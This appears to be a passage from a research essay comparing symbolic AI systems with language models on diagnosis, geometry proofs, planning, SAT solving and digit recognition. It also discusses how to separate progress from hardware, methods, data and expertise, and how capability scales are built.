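According to the press release's title, the traditional system outperformed the language models, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With laboratory results, DXplain led GPT-4 by three cases. Its score fell by the same number when it received only the relevant findings, so how people prepared its input mattered as much as which of the two programs they used. The researchers work at the laboratory that develops DXplain, although blinding and a fixed list of acceptable answers left them little room to favour it.

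GPT-4 and Gemini had to find the important facts in several paragraphs of text, while doctors had already picked them out for DXplain. But DXplain received less detail, because it records laboratory values only in relative terms such as high or normal.

Their mistakes differed too. When every version of each case is counted, DXplain missed nine diagnoses, and at least one language model found six of those. Between them, the three programs listed the right answer in 33 of the 36 cases. Some of DXplain's errors came from identifiable faults in its knowledge. In one case of aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, it gave too much weight to the three-week duration of the patient's chest pain. A developer can find and correct a weight like that in DXplain much more easily than in a language model.

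The study is good evidence that a well-maintained expert system could match the general-purpose models of early 2024 at listing diagnoses if doctors prepared its input, but weak evidence that the expert system was better.

### Published hospital cases from 1982 to 2025

Researchers have tested diagnostic programs for even longer on another set of cases, the Massachusetts General Hospital case conferences that the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published since 1923. In each, a doctor reasons aloud about a difficult patient before learning the confirmed diagnosis.

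In 1982 Randolph Miller, Harry Pople and Jack Myers reported a test of INTERNIST-1, an expert system for internal medicine, on 19 of these cases. The patients had 43 confirmed diagnoses between them. INTERNIST-1 identified 25, the doctors who had treated the patients identified 28, and the doctors who discussed the cases in the journal identified 35.

Language models improved quickly on cases of the same type. *Harnessing the open access version of ChatGPT for enhanced clinical opinions* (Tenner, Cottone and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 listed the final diagnosis in 42.5% of 40 cases. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview did so in 78.3% of 143 cases and put the correct diagnosis first in 52%. On 70 cases from an earlier study, o1-preview gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 88.6%, compared with 72.9%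 for GPT-4. An improvement of that size would more than close the three-case gap between GPT-4 and DXplain, but it might not carry over to the unpublished cases.

INTERNIST-1's score of 25 out of 43, or 58%, falls between those of GPT-3.5 and o1-preview, but the scores are not comparable. INTERNIST-1 had to identify every major illness a patient had, while programs taking the newer tests only had to include one final diagnosis in a list. People also had to enter findings in INTERNIST-1's own terms, as they did for DXplain.

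A fair comparison is still possible because the old cases are still available. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) introduced CPC-Bench, a benchmark built from all 7,102 conferences published up to February 2025. Its ten tasks include diagnosis, choosing the next test, finding the right scientific citation and reading medical images. On the text-only tasks, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 76%. The researchers' own system, CaBot, which combines o3 with a search tool for medical papers, scored 81%. These scores are averages over several tasks, not diagnostic success rates. To compare old and new programs directly, someone could give a current model the 19 cases from 1982 and score its answers by the 1982 rules.

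Such a test would have to account for leakage, since the cases and their solutions have been in print for decades and may be in a model's training data. So far, leakage does not seem to explain the high scores. o1-preview listed the diagnosis in 79.8% of the cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% of those published afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Buckley and colleagues also found similar performance on newer cases.

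A bigger problem is that the journal's cases are tidier than real medicine. By publication, doctors have chosen the right tests and left out much that was irrelevant. Buckley and colleagues tested the effect of this by revealing cases to o3 one event at a time. After the first event, o3 listed the correct diagnosis in 27% of cases, and by the fifth the figure had risen by 28 percentage points. Much of a high score on a complete case therefore depends on investigations doctors have already done. This applies equally to INTERNIST-1 and so favours neither era, but it limits what any of these scores can show about diagnosis in a clinic.

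CaBot's results on unsolved cases also depended on whether the diagnosis was already in the text it was given. It received referral letters for 72 patients with undiagnosed illnesses, and in 64% of cases it named the specific disease or gene that specialists had confirmed or suspected. In a group of 26 cases whose letters did not mention the diagnosis, it did so 31% of the time.

### Wu's method and AlphaGeometry

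Geometry makes a clearer test than medicine because a proof is either valid or not, whereas medical experts can disagree about the right answer. Geometry also has a strong symbolic method from 1978, named after the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün.

Wu's method turns geometry into algebra. It gives each point coordinates, writes the assumptions and the conclusion as polynomial equations, and then checks whether the conclusion follows by eliminating variables one at a time. For example, take the theorem that an angle in a semicircle is a right angle. Put the ends of the diameter at A = (−1, 0) and B = (1, 0), and let C = (*x*, *y*) be another point on the circle. The assumption is

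*x*² + *y*² − 1 = 0

The lines CA and CB are perpendicular if (−1 − *x*)(1 − *x*) + *y*² = 0. Multiplying out gives *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 0, which is the original assumption, so the theorem is true. Harder problems need many more variables and can exhaust a computer's memory.

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, combines symbolic and learned parts. A symbolic engine applies geometric rules until it finds a proof or runs out of new facts. If it finds no proof, a language model trained on 100 million artificial examples suggests a point to add to the diagram, and the engine tries again. Its developers reported that it solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, while Wu's method solved ten.

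Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reran Wu's method in different software. They translated the problems by hand and allowed a laptop five minutes for each. Wu's method solved 15 problems, all but one within five seconds. They could not try four others because the software could not express them. The 15 included two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry had missed.

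In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) then questioned how much AlphaGeometry's language model had contributed. They rewrote the symbolic engine to run about 20 times faster and replaced the language model with random choices of extra points. This version solved 25 problems. Their full program, HAGeo, solved 28. It prioritizes points with promising properties, such as a place where three lines meet. They also found an error in one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs, which reduced its total to 24.

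| Method | Neural network | Solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's method, as first reported | No | 10 |
| Wu's method, rerun | No | 15 |
| Wu's method plus a rule-based engine | No | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 24 (25 as first reported) |
| Random extra points | No | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry plus Wu's method | Yes | 27 |
| HAGeo | No | 28 |

The first comparison made the old method look much weaker than it was. This can happen whenever the builders of a new system also run its rivals, because they know their own program best and have little reason to perfect the others. AlphaGeometry's developers had also tried adding points by fixed rules, without the language model, and reported only 18 solutions.

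Duan and colleagues' experiment has the same weakness in reverse, since they ran AlphaGeometry themselves on a larger set of 409 problems. AlphaGeometry solved 43%, random points 50% and HAGeo 64%. But they had cut back AlphaGeometry's search to fit the time limit, and the random method had the advantage of their faster engine. The results show that a fast engine and thousands of random guesses could match what the language model had achieved on the 30 problems, but not that the language model was useless. HAGeo is also a new program, so its success is evidence for symbolic methods rather than for the programs of the 1970s.

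The choice of problems helped all these programs, because the 30 problems were ones that people could rewrite in a specialised geometric language. AlphaGeometry solved 80% of them but only 54% of all the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, according to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025). Its successor solved 84% of that full set. Translating the problems is also difficult. When Duan and colleagues used GPT-4o to convert contest problems for their larger test, less than 20% of its translations passed a numerical check, and people had to revise the rest.

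### Classical planners and language models

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In a delivery problem, the plan might be to load a package in Paris, drive to London and unload it. A classical planner is a symbolic system that searches through possible sequences, guided by estimates of how far each state is from the goal. LAMA, which won an international planning competition in 2008, is the planner researchers most often use as a baseline for language models.

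Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, met most of the conditions for a direct test. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, so that no model could have memorised the solutions. All the programs read the same formal descriptions, and a separate program checked every plan. One domain was the blocks world, with up to 477 blocks. The researchers also made a second version of each task, replacing meaningful names such as "truck" and "drive" with random strings. This doesn't affect a classical planner but removes clues that a language model might use.

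| Program | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a 2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

GPT-5 tied with LAMA, but LAMA was no longer the best symbolic planner. Scorpion Maidu solved 30 more tasks, so a comparison with LAMA alone would have overstated GPT-5's progress. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the ordinary tasks than either planner, and on the tasks with random names it solved only three fewer than Scorpion Maidu.

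Gemini recognised a familiar puzzle behind the random names in four of the eight domains, so it may have been recalling solutions from its training. But it lost seven tasks in those four domains and seven in the other four, so recall is unlikely to be the main reason for its success.

Gemini's lead on the ordinary tasks depends on the mix of domains. It solved 89 of the 90 tasks in two domains with repetitive solutions, one about serving sandwiches and the other about collecting spanners to tighten nuts. LAMA solved 33 of these and Scorpion Maidu 53. On the other 270 tasks, Scorpion Maidu led with 181, followed by LAMA with 171 and Gemini with 156. Gemini was especially weak at planning routes for planetary rovers, solving 16 of 45 tasks compared with LAMA's 34.

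The planners used far less computing power than the language models. Each planner had one processor core, eight gigabytes of memory and up to 30 minutes per task, and often needed only seconds. DeepSeek-R1, one of the weaker language models in the study, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory to run. The experiment therefore shows what each program could achieve with its usual resources. A contest on equal hardware would have excluded the language models. The researchers also did not let the models use tools, which would have allowed a model to run LAMA itself.

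### Breadth

Each of these tests covers a single domain, which suits the old programs. LAMA can't take a patient's history, DXplain can't plan a delivery route, and ELIZA can't do either. OpenAI's general-purpose models took the conversation, diagnosis and planning tests without being rebuilt for each one. Part of this breadth was needing less human preparation, since the models read the hospital cases as doctors had written them. A diagnosis score alone doesn't measure that breadth.

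Newer programs also handle a wider range of problems within mathematics. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) recounts that Google DeepMind needed two specialised systems at the 2024 olympiad, AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof, which together finished one point short of a gold medal. Both relied on formal languages and symbolic checking. A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems with proofs in ordinary language, reaching the gold-medal standard. Either model could attempt geometry, algebra and number theory without a separate program for each.

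Two programs that tie in one domain can get different scores on a broader test. LAMA and GPT-5 both solved 57% of the planning tasks. If a test gave equal weight to planning, diagnosis and conversation, LAMA would score zero on two parts and 19% overall, while GPT-5 would get credit for all three. Adding more domains would lower LAMA's total further, even though its planning would be no worse.

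## How much progress came from machines, methods, data and expertise?

LAMA and GPT-5 tied on the planning tasks while using very different amounts of computing power, which their scores don't reflect. Similarly, a rise in scores over the years doesn't show how much of the improvement came from faster computers, better methods, more training data or more expert knowledge.

The mix differs between the eras. Builders of symbolic systems mostly improved them by adding knowledge or writing a better search procedure. Faster computers also helped, because they let a program search further while it worked on a problem. Learned systems also need data, and they do much of their computing in advance, during training. People still supply expertise, but they use it to design the network and choose its training data rather than to write rules about a subject such as infections.

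A laboratory can isolate one cause of progress over a few months, as Microsoft's speech researchers did when they trained the same network on more recordings. But machines, methods, data and expertise all change together over decades, so researchers have to separate their effects afterwards by testing combinations of old and new parts.

### Old solvers on new computers

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, asks whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Suppose a host wants to invite Ann or Bob, will not have Ann without Bob, and will not have Bob without Carol:

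(A or B) and (not A or B) and (not B or C)

The host can satisfy all three conditions by inviting Bob and Carol, with or without Ann. Three people allow only eight guest lists, but 100 people allow about 10³⁰, so a program needs a better method than trying them all.

SAT solvers are symbolic systems. In the early 1990s, the leading ones guessed a value for a variable, worked out the consequences, and went back when they reached a contradiction. Later solvers also work out which guesses caused the contradiction and add a condition that rules out that combination, so they don't repeat the mistake elsewhere in the search. Researchers call this clause learning, but it doesn't need training data because the solver derives each new condition from the problem it is solving.

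For *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran three old solvers and three new ones on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems.

| Solver | Year | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
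| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| *Average of the old solvers* | | *53* | *80* |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| *Average of the new solvers* | | *94* | *191* |

On average, the new computer alone added 27 problems and the new solvers alone added 41. Together they added 138, which is 70 more than the sum of the separate gains.

Those 70 problems needed both improvements, so how they are divided depends on which improvement is counted first. If the computer is counted first, it gets credit for 27 problems and the solvers get the other 111, or 80% of the total. If the solvers are counted first, they get 41, or 30%. Averaging the two orders gives the solvers 55%, but this is a convention, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer it.

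The combined improvement is also much larger than the product of the two separate effects. In terms of odds (problems solved divided by problems not solved), the new computer improved the old solvers' average by a factor of about 1.9. On the old computer, switching to the new solvers improved it by a factor of about 2.5. If the effects were independent, they would multiply to about 4.6, but the actual factor was about 59. That figure is rough because the new solvers left only nine problems unsolved on the new computer, but rounding can't explain such a large gap.

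This is probably because people write solvers for the computers they have. MapleSat19, which had won a 2019 competition, did best on the new computer but was the worst of the new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suspect its data structures, its rules for learning and restarting, and heavy tuning for modern hardware. The old solvers varied even more in how much they gained from the new computer. It let siege solve 56 more problems and Grasp only three more, so the effect of hardware depends on the program.

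Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware, but the evidence that algorithms mattered more is slight. The old solvers on the new computer and the new solvers on the old computer each solved 124 problems as a group, counting every problem that at least one solver in the group solved.

The choice of old solvers also affects the answer. Fichte and colleagues left out some older solvers, including SATO and satz, because they did so badly. SATO solved 15 problems on the old computer and 19 on the new one, while satz solved seven and nine. If the old solvers had all been like these, the newer hardware would have seemed to make almost no difference. The problems probably favoured the new solvers too, since they came from competitions in 2009 and 2012 and developers had often used them for tuning.

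### Finding and running old programs

Fichte and colleagues had trouble finding and running twenty-year-old code. They searched online for solvers from a 1992 competition and found none. The developer of the solver siege had retired and its source code seemed to be lost, although the compiled program still ran. A compiled copy of BerkMin, another strong solver, turned up in a backup but needed a system library too old for current versions of Linux. They had to edit some of the source code they did have before a modern compiler would accept it. Versions compiled for 64-bit machines often crashed or solved fewer problems than 32-bit versions.

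Researchers proposed a standard file format for SAT problems in 1993 and still use it, so nobody had to translate the problems the way doctors had to translate the input for DXplain.

Friends and colleagues contributed machines dating back to 1995, but the oldest suitable one was from 1999, because a modern operating system and solver together need at least a gigabyte of memory. Old operating systems don't run on new hardware, so both computers ran modern ones, and the old solvers that came as source code benefited from a modern compiler. The "1999" results are therefore not quite what a user would have seen in 1999.

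People copy and keep good programs, so the old solvers that still run are probably better than was typical for their time. Fichte and colleagues decided against an open competition between old and new solvers, because today's developers would start optimising their solvers for old hardware and distort the comparison.

### A neural network from 1989

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy did a similar experiment with a learned system. He rebuilt a neural network for reading handwritten digits from postal codes, which Yann LeCun and colleagues described in 1989. The network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small images. Karpathy could not obtain the original images, so he shrank digits from the MNIST dataset to the same size. He also had to guess some details the 1989 paper left out.

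The original network got 5.0% of its 2,007 test digits wrong, and Karpathy's copy got 4.09% wrong. Karpathy then updated the method step by step, keeping the size of the network and the number of training images the same.

| Version | Test error |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the 1989 network | 4.09% |
| With a modern error measure during training | 4.38% |
| And a modern rule for adjusting the parameters | 3.59% |
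| And training images shifted by up to one pixel | 2.19% |
| And dropout, with a simpler function in each unit | 1.59% |
| 1989 method with about seven times as many images | 2.74% |
| Modern method with about seven times as many images | 1.25% |

The first change made the test result slightly worse. The network now got every training image right, which meant it was partly memorising them. Shifting the images reduced the memorising by training it on each digit in several slightly different positions. Dropout switches off some of the network's units at random during training, so the network can't depend too much on any one of them.

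Training the same network on the same data took three days on a 1989 workstation and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop, but the network made about as many mistakes either way. The modern method needed roughly four times as much training, which would have taken 12 days on the old workstation, so someone who knew in 1989 what Karpathy knew in 2022 could have cut the error by about 60% without a better machine. The faster computer mainly helped with the research, because Karpathy could test an idea in minutes.

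The gains from method and data overlapped when measured in percentage points, but hardly at all in proportional terms. The modern method alone removed 2.50 percentage points of error and the extra images alone removed 1.35, but together they removed only 2.84. In the SAT result, by contrast, the two changes together achieved more than the sum of their separate gains. Proportionally, the modern method alone left 39% of the original error and the extra images alone left 67%, so if their effects were independent, the two together would leave 26%, an error rate of 1.07%. The actual rate was 1.25%, a difference of about four misclassified images.

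Karpathy soon ran out of easy improvements. Some important later inventions help mainly in much larger networks, and a tiny version of a modern vision network did worse than the 1989 design. He concluded that further gains would probably require a bigger network and therefore a more powerful computer.

Karpathy's follow-up, *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, applies the same thinking to AlexNet, whose design LeCun would have recognised in 1989. Karpathy gives most of the credit for AlexNet's success in 2012 to thousands of engineers who made chips faster and disks larger, and to the people behind the image search and the online labour market that supplied ImageNet with pictures and labels. Data is hard to treat as a separate cause here, because collecting ImageNet took machines, software and a great deal of human work.

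### Algorithmic efficiency

Nobody can retrain today's largest models dozens of times to see what each change contributed, so researchers instead estimate algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computation a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If an old method needs 10²⁴ training operations to reach some score and a new method needs 10²³, the new one is ten times as efficient. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains this with a graph of capability against training computation. A better method shifts the curve to the left, so developers can reach the same capability with less computation, or greater capability with the same amount.

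Despite its name, the measure usually includes improvements in data. Epoch AI, for example, counts the filtering of training text as a software innovation. Data improvements may make up a large part of the total. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared advances in language models between 2019 and 2025 with advances in the text used to train them. The early dataset held about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The later datasets were far larger, and their makers had trained programs to pick out the most useful text. Better data accounted for most of the gain, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on the models mattered much less.

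Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the overall rate of improvement. They gave each model a single capability number, *C*, based on its scores on many benchmarks, and related it to the number of operations in its training, *F*:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability rises with computation, and *b* is the quality of the method, including the data. If *b* rises by Δ*b*, developers can reach the same capability with e^(Δ*b*/*k*) times less computation.

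The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, the models differ in size but share a training recipe. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the leading models of all companies, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the training computation needed for a given capability fell roughly sixfold each year.

The uncertainty is very large, because *k* appears in an exponent and is estimated from only 12 models. The estimated yearly gain is fourfold using the Llama 2 family and twentyfold using the Llama 3.1 family. Ho and colleagues put the full range at a factor of 1 to 50, where 1 means no improvement.

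Anthropic has records of its own training runs, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, likewise wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, that total includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A reply there points out that the strongest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to discover better methods.

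Kaplan adds that public estimates of the models' training computation have usually been too high. If outsiders overestimated by the same factor every year, a yearly rate like the one from Ho and colleagues would not change. But if that factor has grown, methods have improved faster than the rate calculated from those estimates.

### How gains depend on scale

Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation for small and large models, but they did not have enough data to test this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence against the assumption.

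Researchers later trained small networks, changing one component at a time, to explain a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Most changes saved less than half of the computation. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency, but the changes together achieved only a 7.9-fold improvement. Even with generous allowances for inventions the researchers did not test, the total gain at this scale stayed below 100-fold.

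Much of the missing gain appeared when they looked at larger scales. They compared LSTMs, a kind of network that reads text one word at a time, with transformers, which process many words at once and underlie today's language models. Transformers needed 7.9 times less computation than LSTMs to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. They then extrapolated to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the 2023 level on the trend for notable models, and estimated a total gain of about 3,360 times, including a factor of 352 from the switch to transformers.

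The measured gain from a new method can grow with computation even if neither the old method nor the new one improves. Suppose the error that training can remove falls in proportion to *C*^(−0.08) with an old method and *C*^(−0.10) with a new one, where *C* is now the amount of computation. The new method then needs only *C*^0.8 to match the old one, a gain of *C*^0.2, so the measured gain rises tenfold each time developers use 100,000 times more computation. The SAT solvers behaved similarly. The new ones solved 41 more problems than the old ones on the slow computer and 111 more on the fast one.

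The figure of 3,360 is uncertain. The networks in the experiment had at most 29 million parameters, and extrapolating so far from them turns a small error in an exponent into a large error in the figure. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test the effect of data, and they measured only how well networks predict text. Kaplan notes that this leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to do things like solve science problems and write code. But the basic finding that most of the gain came from changes that matter more at larger scale would hold even if the total were considerably wrong.

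The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large models with a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the network for each word. The series gains about 63% in efficiency each year relative to LSTMs, but nothing relative to ordinary transformers, because it is always twice as efficient as they are.

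This matters less over short periods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a company that trains a model with 10²⁵ operations one year and 3 × 10²⁵ the next. If the old method would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, the new method looks about 3 times as efficient. If the company instead tested the new method at the old scale, it would find a gain of 2.5. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why it is safer to compare each year's method with the previous year's than with one from 2012.

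Even machines and methods are hard to separate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers have to work hard to keep ever larger groups of faster chips busy. If they succeed, the chips run at the same share of their maximum speed as before, and the company trains a bigger model. An outsider would record more computation and no improvement in algorithms, although the engineers' ideas made the larger training run possible.

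### Programs that nobody trained

MYCIN cannot be plotted on a graph of capability against training computation. Nobody trained it, so *F* is zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Its competence came from the time that doctors and programmers spent on its rules, so the lack of training computation does not make it infinitely efficient. One could count that time in person-years, but there is no fixed rate for converting person-years into computer operations. Harpy is a borderline case. It fitted its sound templates to recordings, but the 13 hours of computing that built its network mostly combined knowledge that people had written.

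Counting the computation that search programs use on each problem allows a fair comparison between two SAT solvers or two theorem provers. But language models use an enormous amount of computation once, in training, and then much less for each answer. Whether a solver or a language model is more efficient therefore depends on how many answers the training computation is divided among.

Researchers could also measure the value of MYCIN's rules by counting the computer operations needed to train a neural network to match MYCIN. But that count would fall every time training methods improved, even though the rules had not changed.

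### Counting the neglected costs

Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, suggest recording all of a system's costs beside its performance. They list eight resources: data, knowledge, software, hardware, human handling (which they call manipulation), computation, network facilities and time. For a user who can put a price on everything, the value of a system is then

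*U* = *B*(ψ) − Σ *C*ₓ(*r*ₓ)

where *B*(ψ) is the benefit from performance ψ, and *C*ₓ(*r*ₓ) is the cost of using an amount *r*ₓ of resource *x*.

Users value these resources differently. A large company may pay for much more computation to get a small improvement, while a student with a laptop can't. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues therefore propose a test of progress that doesn't require deciding how much each resource is worth. A new system counts as progress if it extends the Pareto front, the set of best available trade-offs. A system is on the front if no other system is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one.

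Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tried this on DeepMind's programs for board games, comparing playing strength, computation and reliance on human players. AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the first version of AlphaGo, used less computation and learned without human games, so the first version was no longer on the front. AlphaZero was not on the front either, but they still call it a breakthrough because it could play Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. Their test can miss an important advance like this unless breadth is one of the dimensions. It also requires information that developers often leave out, and none of the papers on these programs accounted for hardware.

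The planning experiment shows how the test works across the eras. GPT-5 caught up with the planner LAMA, but it did not extend the front because it solved fewer tasks than the symbolic planner Scorpion Maidu and needed far more computation. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the tasks with ordinary names than either planner, which extended the front at the high-computation end. If breadth also counts, GPT-5 is on the front too, because Scorpion Maidu can only plan.

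In diagnosis, the comparison also includes human labour. When given all the findings in a case, DXplain scored slightly higher than GPT-4. It takes little computation to run, but it relied on forty years of expert maintenance and on doctors to prepare every case. GPT-4 needed neither, but its training took an enormous amount of computation. Both systems belong on the Pareto front because neither is better in every respect.

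A hospital choosing between two such systems would need to know how many cases it has. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues separate the cost of building a system from the cost of each use. Suppose a hand-built program costs $10 million to build and $51 per case, mostly for a doctor's time, while a learned one costs $110 million to build and $1 per case. The hand-built program is cheaper overall for up to two million cases. But if the learned system is a general-purpose model that also translates, writes code and answers questions, the hospital might count only a tenth of its building cost, or $11 million, towards diagnosis. The learned system then becomes cheaper after 20,000 cases. In this invented example, spreading the building cost across many tasks affects the comparison much more than a few extra correct diagnoses would.

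Automated telephone menus saved companies money on staff but made customers spend longer on the phone, and that extra time doesn't appear in the accounts. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues therefore don't count the menus as an improvement on every dimension. They also think that a method slightly worse than the best ones can be worth keeping if it is very different from the leading method, in case the leading method stops improving. Neural networks were in that position in the late 1990s, when support vector machines had better scores.

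### Should built-in knowledge count?

An expert's knowledge is one of the costs of building an AI system, but the AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that it should also change what we conclude about the system. Developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task by writing in the solution or supplying unlimited training data. A high score may therefore reflect the developers' intelligence and be little evidence of the program's. Hernández-Orallo made the same point when he remarked that it was really Deep Blue's research team that had beaten Kasparov.

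Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out several weights, his formula averages the following ratio over a range of tasks:

difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

The numerator of Chollet's measure is larger when a task differs more from anything the system has prepared for. The denominator counts both what developers built in and what the system has learned from. MYCIN does badly on this measure because people wrote in nearly everything it knew and it could not acquire a new skill by itself. AlphaGo is also marked down because it needed more games than a person could see in thousands of years. Learned systems therefore don't automatically do better than symbolic ones on this measure.

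The quantities in the formula are hard to measure. Adding knowledge to experience requires a common unit, and Chollet's is based on the length of the shortest program that would do a given job. No general procedure can calculate that length. It is also hard to tell which tasks are new to a language model trained on much of the internet.

The usual reply is that users care only about performance. A patient with meningitis needs the right drug, whether the advice comes from a doctor's rule or from a model with a billion fitted parameters. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues took a similar view a year before Chollet's paper. They noted that people may regard using too much data or built-in knowledge as cheating, and argued that whether it is cheating depends mostly on what the resource costs.

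This is a good reply if the task stays the same, but many users' tasks change. When a new disease appears, someone has to write new rules for a program like MYCIN, and a system that could learn about the disease from a few cases would save that work. Users then have a practical reason to care about the ability Chollet wants to measure, even if they have no interest in intelligence itself. The developers of the AlphaGo programs, for example, built in some knowledge of Go, such as which moves are legal. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues observe that this knowledge requires no extra work when the program plays another match of Go, but may matter a great deal when someone wants the program to play a different game.

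## Can one scale cover both eras?

A single scale of capability would let researchers put MYCIN, LAMA and GPT-5 on one graph and see how fast AI has improved. Researchers have built such a scale for recent language models. Whether it can also cover symbolic systems depends on what people want to conclude from it and whether any tests connect the two eras.

### Which claims need which scale

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Places in a race show that the first runner was faster than the second, but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal steps stand for equal amounts, so the rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the rise from 20°C to 30°C. But zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, as length does, so a six-metre rope is twice as long as a three-metre one.

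The claim that one program is better than another needs only an ordinal scale. "Progress is accelerating" needs an interval scale, because it compares the sizes of two gains. "Ten times better" needs a ratio scale, and so does "capability is growing exponentially", which means capability multiplies by the same factor every year.

Progress on ImageNet can appear to slow down or speed up, depending on how the change is calculated. The winning error rate fell by 5.0 percentage points from 2013 to 2014 and by 3.1 points from 2014 to 2015, which looks like a slowdown. Proportionally, it fell by 43% and then by 47%, which looks like a slight speed-up. The error rate is a ratio scale for counting mislabelled photographs, but the data don't show how the number of errors relates to skill at recognising objects. The 2015 winner was the best so far by either calculation.

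In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes the same point about people. Someone who answers six out of ten questions correctly on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who answers four, but not 50% better.

### How a capability index works

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines the results of many benchmarks into one number for each model. It uses the method that Ho and colleagues developed with funding from Google DeepMind, and from which they also estimated algorithmic efficiency. The method predicts a system's score on a benchmark as

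score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the system's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the logistic curve, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*). A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Apart from the slope, this is the formula that fitted the theorem provers Vampire 4.9 and Prover9. The slope is steep if a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because a small rise in capability then takes a system from failing most of them to passing most of them. If the questions range from easy to hard, the slope is gentler.

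Suppose two systems score 88% and 27% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. To get from a score to a capability, take the natural logarithm of the odds of success:

ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2.0

ln(0.27/0.73) ≈ −1.0

The better system is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and the other is one unit below, so they are about three units apart. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, the same scores would put them 1.5 units apart.

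Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so a computer starts with every *C* and *D* at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Despite the gaps, a model that took tests X and Y can be compared with one that took Y and Z, because both took Y.

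The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues gave a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 to WinoGrande, a large collection of questions modelled on the Winograd schemas. On that scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch AI's public index uses larger numbers, and on it GPT-4 scores about 126 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page gives that model 156, but the index is an interval scale at best, so the score doesn't mean the model is 24% more capable than GPT-4.

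### Why the tests must overlap

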